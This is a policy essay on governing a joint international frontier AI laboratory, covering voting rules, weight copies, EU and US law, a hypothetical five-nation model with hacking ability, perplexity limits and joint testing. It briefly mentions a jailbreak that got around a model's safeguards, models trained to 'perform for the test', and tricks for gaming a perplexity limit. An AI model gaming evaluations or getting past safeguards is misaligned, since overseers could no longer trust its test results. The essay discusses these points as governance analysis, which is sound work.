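In its commentary on the Franco-German plan, CFG cited the problems of earlier European ventures and urged the founders to move "away from consensus-based models", but did not recommend a particular majority. The advice makes sense for routine matters such as hiring and research budgets, where seven separate vetoes could block many decisions. But the members cannot reverse the release of a model, so a government might reasonably accept majority votes on the budget and still want a veto over release.

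#### The Intelsat model

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed Intelsat as a different model in its 2025 essay *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat was an international organisation that ran communications satellites from 1964 until it became a private company in 2001. Its history shows how a dominant country can share control without giving up most of its influence.

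Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, the American company Comsat managed the satellites and at first had 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 per cent. Comsat could therefore block such a decision alone, but needed about a third of the other members' votes to pass one.

The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, reduced American power. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors together holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. Because of the second option, even the largest member needed at least three allies to block a decision.

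A similar rule might suit a joint AI project led by the United States. The United States would have a large say from the start, and its partners could expect their say to grow. But Intelsat's members mostly wanted the same thing, cheap and reliable international communications, and a member could use a satellite without being able to copy it. Members of an AI project might want copies of the model's weights, and voting rights would matter little to a member that had a copy and was willing to break the agreement.

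### Weights, licences and national versions

*Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory that would do sensitive work with in-house teams and earn part of its income by licensing technology. CERN's rule is to publish its results, but this laboratory would have to keep at least some of its results private in order to sell licences to them. Its members would then need rules about who receives those results.

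The blueprint would combine the in-house teams with a second track, in which programme directors fund work at universities and companies. This idea comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme managers wide freedom to choose projects. The project could keep its most sensitive models in a secure building while outside researchers work on safer problems. This division would fail if the outside researchers needed the sensitive models to do useful work, which is likely for research on how those models behave.

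CFG recommends teams of several nationalities and employers, partly so that money and computing time go to the best projects rather than back to the country that paid for them. It also warns that the laboratory would attract spies and thieves. In mixed teams, each partner would have to trust the others' staff vetting, as Urenco's partners did before the Khan theft.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries should train models jointly. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so partners save money by doing it once. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country could pay for its own population's use. Their proposal would guarantee members access to the resulting models.

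Members could get that access in two ways. The project could run the model on its own computers and have members send requests to it, which would let the project monitor use and cut off a member that broke the rules. Alternatively, each member could hold its own copy of the weights, which a member that feared being cut off would prefer. The memo's argument for sovereignty points towards national copies, since it warns at length about foreign suppliers who can restrict or end a service. A joint project could do the same to a member that fell out with the others.

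Under the Project Tapestry plan, participants would train a model together and then produce separate national versions. Abecassis and colleagues mention a similar idea, "pooled pre-training", in which countries share the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Each country could then adapt the shared model to its own language, laws and public services without asking the others, and none would need a veto over another's version. For example, France could build a version that handled French administrative law, while Poland could build one that worked better in Polish.

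National versions are less useful for disagreements about danger. If the shared model had learned enough biology to help someone make a weapon, each national version would start with that knowledge. One country could train its version to refuse such requests, but this would not protect the country from another version without that restriction. The partners would still need to agree on what the shared model may learn, even if they left everything else to each country.

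### How much the partners would need to spend

Proponents disagree widely on how much money a joint project needs. Petropoulos and colleagues estimated 30 to 35 billion euros for the first three years, at least thirty times EFAI's initial funding if that is close to 1 billion. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost 2.8 billion dollars in 2027 and 6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers for it would cost 10.8 billion dollars in 2027.

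By these figures, EFAI could not pay for even one leading training run in its first year. Public computers would cover part of the cost, but 11,400 chips is less than half the 24,000 in the German supercomputer Jupiter. EFAI's interest in untested designs may be a sensible response, since a new method that needed less computing would be worth more to a small laboratory than a late copy of an American model.

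In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues, who support pooling resources, cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They acknowledge that both fell short of the leading models, so the examples are better evidence that a joint project could stay close to the frontier than that it could catch up. They also accept that keeping pace would probably take much more investment.

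The memo is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many a partnership could attract, because it includes people who left home long ago and have jobs, families and large computing budgets in America. The memo's suggestion that bridge powers could "call home" a majority of leading researchers depends on a public mission and high salaries outweighing those ties.

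A government could also save money by using open models, whose weights anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models lag behind the best closed ones, though in their memo they put the gap at more than six months in one place and only three months, for some models, in another. They also expect governments to stop companies from releasing weights once models become dangerous enough. This second argument is stronger, because a country with a good open model today has no assurance that anyone will publish its successor. But a government that only wants AI for hospitals and offices may not need the newest model, and could spend the money on adapting open models that are already available.

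### Building before limits

Critics of a "CERN for AI" object that it puts money and diplomatic effort into building AI when limiting it is more urgent. A joint laboratory would not bind the companies and states outside it, and most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. If the danger comes from any developer that trains a sufficiently powerful model, a careful laboratory in Europe would not reduce it. Binding limits on all developers, with inspectors to verify compliance, would address the danger directly. CERN is a poor guide here because its founders did not need to restrain rival laboratories.

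Petropoulos and colleagues would reply that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliable, so a laboratory has to do the research first. They call this "uncharted scientific territory" and cite OpenAI's admission that current safety methods would not scale to much more powerful systems. Such research would also help inspectors, who need tests that show whether a model is dangerous. But the need for research does not mean that states must build frontier models together, because researchers could do some of this work on existing models if companies or governments gave them enough access.

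A second reply concerns political influence. Petropoulos and colleagues note the difficulty of overseeing industries that are mostly outside the European Union, and Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to give its members more weight in negotiations on global rules. A frontier model could help because other states would have more reason to bargain with a group that could otherwise act independently. However, a group that fell far behind would gain little bargaining power, and it might become less willing to accept limits after spending billions on its own model.

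States could combine a joint AI laboratory with inspection, as the Treaty of Almelo did for uranium enrichment. The founders could make similar inspection a condition of membership, which would bind the members' own companies as well as the laboratory. States that did not join would still not be bound.

The Multinational AGI Consortium answers the objection most fully because it includes a ban on other developers. It also shows why critics want to start with limits. Without inspectors who could detect a secret training run, members would have to trust rivals to obey the ban, and the consortium could not enforce its monopoly. If inspection and the ban worked well, states might decide that they did not need a joint laboratory.

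### One more competitor

The other main objection is that a joint project would add another competitor to a race that already rewards haste. The organisers of such projects often talk about AI as a race. At the close of the Paris meeting, Macron said of Europe's AI effort as a whole that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", Hürriyet Daily News reported. CFG argues that Europe must act urgently because the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it.

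CFG replies that a public-private non-profit would be under less pressure than a company to "release or perish", and could spend longer on reliability because it would not need to satisfy investors each quarter. This is an advantage, but the governments funding the laboratory may want quick results for reasons such as an election or a rival's new weapon. The plan to hand successful businesses to private investors would also restore some commercial pressure.

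Pooling could reduce the number of competitors if states gave up their national efforts to join. Europe shows little sign of this. At the same Paris meeting, Mistral and the Dutch company ASML announced that they would build computing capacity for advanced models, and eight large companies, including those two, promised further AI projects. EFAI therefore seems to add to these efforts rather than replace them. With about 1 billion euros, it is unlikely to make the leading American companies hurry, though a project on the scale of the 30-billion-euro blueprint might.

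Brundage's plan would do more to slow a race because it would bring competing companies and countries into one project. The leading developers have the most to lose by joining, since they would have to share their advantage. They might agree if they feared an accident or a rival more than they valued their lead. Europe's governments cannot create that incentive alone, and EFAI's seven founders do not include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

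## How the cases' methods would work for a frontier AI model

Suppose Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the United States train a frontier AI model together. Their non-profit laboratory has its headquarters in Paris and rents a computing centre in Texas, where it keeps the model's weights. Before release, testers find that the model can break into simulated company networks without human help. This crosses a danger threshold the five governments set in advance, so they have to decide what to do next.

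European Union law would probably delay a release in France. American export rules could bar the laboratory's foreign staff from accessing the model's weights. Britain wants the model immediately to clear a backlog of benefit claims. Canada and Japan are undecided. These positions are fictional, but the laws are those in force in late 2026.

### What European and American law would do

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of one of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission. It must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", the dangers the model could pose on a large scale. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model, order measures to reduce the risk, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission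 can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to ComplianceHub. For a non-profit with little turnover, losing access to the EU market would probably matter more than the fine.

The delay in the example is an inference, because the Act does not make a developer wait for a permit. A laboratory that sold the model in France before reducing the hacking risk would break the law, so its lawyers would probably advise it to wait. The French government could not waive the rules for its own project, because the Commission enforces them.

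Britain is outside the EU, so the Act would not stop it from using the model at home. An EU member would have less freedom. Suppose Italy had joined and also wanted help with benefit claims. The Act classes software that helps decide who receives benefits as "high-risk". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the extra duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. But the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review, so Italy would still have to wait for the laboratory to reduce the hacking risk.

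American law is harder to predict. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic took the models offline for everyone. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

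The government and its critics disagreed about whether the order was justified. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The order apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, rather than a formal test against an agreed threshold.

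The order's legal basis was also doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. An employee who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a user who types a question never sees them, so calling the answer an export is "a considerable stretch". The American control list also has no entry for model weights, because the Trump administration cancelled the rule that would have created one. The department instead told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence. The joint laboratory could not look up in advance whether it needed one too, and might find out only from a similar letter.

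The United States also examines some models before release. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and to let developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government can then have access to the model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any power to license models, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it has become a licensing system. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By 8 July, the government had cleared a broad launch.

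The government has not published the framework for these reviews. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, and it applies to the joint laboratory, four of the five partners might not be allowed to examine their own model. The classified test covers hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not be reviewed.

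The table shows how the two sets of rules would probably apply if the joint laboratory received a letter like Anthropic's. This is an inference, since no joint project has yet tested either set.

| Step | EU AI Act | American order |
|---|---|---|
| A British engineer in Texas opens the weights | Probably no barrier before release | Needs a licence, unless the engineer is a lawful US resident |
| The laboratory copies the weights to Paris | Probably no barrier before release | Needs a licence |
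| British officials send questions to the model in Texas | No barrier, since the use is outside the EU | Needs a licence, on doubtful legal grounds |
| French companies buy access | Laboratory must first assess and reduce the risk | Needs a licence, on doubtful legal grounds |
| The laboratory lets anyone download the weights | Laboratory must first assess and reduce the risk | Needs a licence beforehand, but export rules may no longer apply to copies afterwards |

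### One law for everyone, or several that count as equal

If the partners followed ITER's example, they would adopt the host state's safety law. With France as host, the European Commission would judge whether the laboratory had reduced the risk enough, and Britain would have to accept the delay. But the AI Act has no equivalent of ITER's hold points, so the partners would have to add one to their treaty, for example by forbidding release until the Commission had accepted the laboratory's evidence. American export rules would still apply, as they do to parts for ITER.

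The partners could instead treat the United States as the host, because the weights are in Texas. They would then be promising to obey a framework that four of them might never have read, whereas ITER's members could read French nuclear law before they agreed to follow it.

CERN's method would let the AI laboratory write its own release rules and ask each partner's regulator to certify them as equivalent. Suppose it proposes to sell only to customers whose identity it has checked, and to block requests that look like hacking. The Commission might prefer it to retrain the model until it can no longer pass the hacking test. To decide whether the two approaches protect people equally well, regulators would have to estimate how many attacks each would prevent. CERN's regulators can compare radiation doses, but hacking has no similar unit. The AI regulators could still rely on judgement, but disagreements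 would be harder to resolve.

### National versions and common bans

If each partner controlled its own version of the model, as the space station partners control their own modules, Britain could start using its version to process benefit claims while France waited. But a criminal who got around the British version's safeguards could use it to attack a French hospital. Britain could reduce this risk by giving access only to benefits staff and connecting the model only to the claims system.

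The European Union's approach to stem cell research would add a few bans for everyone. The five governments might agree that nobody may publish the weights or train the model further for cyberattacks, and leave other uses to national law. Britain and France could probably accept this, since Britain would get its benefits system and France would not have to permit the model at home. Someone would have to check that the partners obeyed these bans, however. The Union can audit a laboratory that receives its grants, but a government that secretly retrained its own copy of a model might leave little evidence.

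Neither method helps the foreign staff in Texas. Britain would also need an American licence to receive its own copy of the weights, even if all five governments had agreed to national versions.

### Consultation and sealed access

Under rules like those in the Agreement on Defence Export Controls, Britain would have to tell its partners before using the model, and they would have two months to object. Britain would learn early who opposed the plan, but the partners could still disagree when the two months ended. A default would help, although it could not replace an American licence. For example, Britain could begin after three weeks unless two partners objected, similar to Urenco's four-month rule on research.

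Urenco's sealed centrifuges have a close equivalent in AI. The laboratory could keep the model's weights in Texas, and British officials would send in claims and receive answers without holding a copy. Of the six methods, this one would probably give Britain most of what it wants and still let its partners stop the use later.

However, sealed access would give the United States a great deal of power over the other partners. In June 2026, one letter from Washington led to users worldwide losing access to two models. If something similar happened to the joint model, the British benefits system would stop working, and Britain would have no vote on the decision. Moving the weights to France would make the partners dependent on French and EU authorities instead, and the United States might refuse to license the move.

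Japan would also learn little from sealed access, since its engineers cannot learn how to train a frontier model by asking it questions. However, sealing does not prevent all copying, because a customer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

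### A veto before the weights leave

A country that buys a Typhoon needs spare parts for decades, so the supplier states keep some influence after the sale. A laboratory that supplies a model's weights lacks this source of influence because weights need no spare parts. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in about 13 minutes. The sender can ask for the copy back but cannot know whether the recipient has kept another. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a laboratory that publishes the weights loses control of them altogether.

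Urenco's designs were also easy to copy, but after Khan took them, Pakistan still needed years to build and run centrifuges. Someone who obtained the joint model's weights would only need suitable computers to run it.

A veto over copying the weights is therefore much more useful before the transfer than after it. The laboratory can stop hosted use at any time, so the five governments could reasonably require unanimity for copying the weights but only a majority for hosted use. Requiring consent for re-export would be a poor substitute for a veto before the transfer, since a partner that passed on a copy might never be caught. The laboratory could hide different marks in each partner's copy to help trace a leak, but this would not recover the weights.

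### Approvals that go out of date

The French regulator took almost a year to refuse ITER's request to start welding. An AI laboratory might release several new versions of a model in that time. Governments can act faster. The United States cleared GPT-5.6 within 12 days, but it was deciding alone. Five governments would probably need longer unless they had agreed beforehand on what evidence to accept.

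They would also have to decide when an approval stops being valid. The Typhoon's airworthiness authorities let companies approve minor design changes themselves, and an AI laboratory would want a similar right. But minor changes are harder to recognise in AI. Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to reason, write code and follow instructions. This second stage can make a model much more capable without changing the base model.

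In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect by comparing open models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a wide margin of error (35 to 75 per cent). If the joint laboratory's models behaved similarly, approving the base model would give the governments little assurance about a version trained further six months later. The governments could make approvals expire after a few months or after a set amount of further training. Either limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but easier to enforce than a rule that relied on the laboratory to judge which of its own changes were important.

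### Dependence on companies

Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for private companies, so the joint laboratory would probably need one of these companies as a contractor. The company could then need government approval to explain controlled designs to foreign colleagues, as NASA's contractors did. It might also be unwilling to share its methods, as Dassault reportedly was in the FCAS programme.

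Governments often depend on companies for safety evidence too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, according to the James Madison Institute. The safety accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It provides for independent audits, and President Trump planned a ten-person oversight board (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

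A joint project could demand more because it would be paying. The governments could withhold money or computing time from a contractor until it handed over its test results. They could also place their own inspectors inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan, under which outside evaluators would get access to systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have. They would see more than an inspector on an announced visit. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, so the joint project should make their access a condition of the contract.

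### Perplexity as a possible limit

Two countries can agree on a measured radiation dose even if they disagree about how to stay below the limit. AI has no comparable agreed measure of danger. In late 2026, the leading AI companies began discussing one possible substitute.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

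Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI published its models' scores on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, Stanciuc reported. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

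Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he objected to basing a limit on it, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

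Good evidence supports the first objection. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of its progress in that period came from later stages of training. Ivanov concluded from the comparison of open models that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, although this may not apply to the leading closed models.

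The second objection is also serious. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

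Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules, if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. Pachocki did not name a third party. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for comparing companies, whose scores currently depend partly on how each model divides text into pieces. In a joint project, the treaty organisation could judge compliance and create the shared texts for its members.

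Even a perfectly measured perplexity score would not settle the five partners' dispute, because two models could predict text equally well although only one was good at hacking. The score could still be a useful trigger for closer examination, like France's tritium threshold for nuclear sites. Under such a rule, any joint model that predicted text better than an agreed level would have to pass hacking and biology tests before release. This rule adapts Pachocki's idea but is not Pachocki's proposal.

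### What joint tests by national institutes have achieved

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and some of these have worked together. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They examined the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. A wider international network of institutes has also run joint exercises, starting with a test of an open model from Meta in November 2024. The institutes used these exercises mainly to study testing methods, and found that small differences in how testers set up a test can change a model's score.

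That would let the five partners find out whether they disagree about the model or only about the test. If their institutes agreed on the same hacking tasks, computer tools and number of attempts, they could accept one another's results, as the Typhoon authorities share test evidence. They would still have to decide what to do about a model that fails.

The institutes have no general power to make that decision. The Seoul Statement, an agreement on international cooperation, describes their work as research, testing and guidance, according to LawAI. The institutes' expertise can also differ. LawAI notes that Germany's decision to create an institute seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, although a government official has since suggested a broader role. An institute limited to cybersecurity could help judge the model in the example, but not a model whose dangers were biological.

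A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to answer them, and Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) warn in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that current benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". The American hacking test is classified, which makes it harder to prepare for, but the other four partners would have to trust the result without seeing the questions. Sharing the test among the five institutes but not with the developer would be a reasonable compromise if the United States agreed.

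### What is still physical

Weights are easy to copy, but making them still takes buildings, chips, electricity and skilled people. If the joint laboratory trained on 100,000 chips and each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, its computing centre would need 150 megawatts. That much power use would be hard to hide from the host country's government. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The older methods suit this physical side of AI well, because a host state can regulate the site, inspectors can count chips as they count nuclear material, and partners can vet the staff.

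Physical measures can also protect the weights themselves. If the laboratory limited the Texas centre's outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, sending out a terabyte would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. The connection could still carry written answers to thousands of users at once. The five governments could also enforce the veto by each holding part of the digital key that unlocks the weights, so that nobody could make a usable copy without the consent of all five. This would work only if the computers running the model kept the unlocked weights secure, since a thief could otherwise take them from there.

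These controls are weaker once a copy of the model has left the laboratory. A single server with eight large chips can hold a one-terabyte model, so a thief would need far less equipment to use it than the laboratory needed to train it. Limiting the supply of chips could stop the thief from training a more powerful successor or serving millions of users, but it probably could not stop a small group from using one copy to break into networks. Staff can also leave with knowledge of how to train the next model, as Khan left with knowledge of centrifuges.

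The counter-case is therefore strongest for training, which needs large and expensive equipment. But whoever controls the training site also has the most power. In the example, that is the United States, whatever voting rule the treaty contains. The other four would have the best chance of changing this before training began, when they could still refuse to pay unless the laboratory built a second computing centre outside the United States and obtained an American licence to keep a working copy of the model there.
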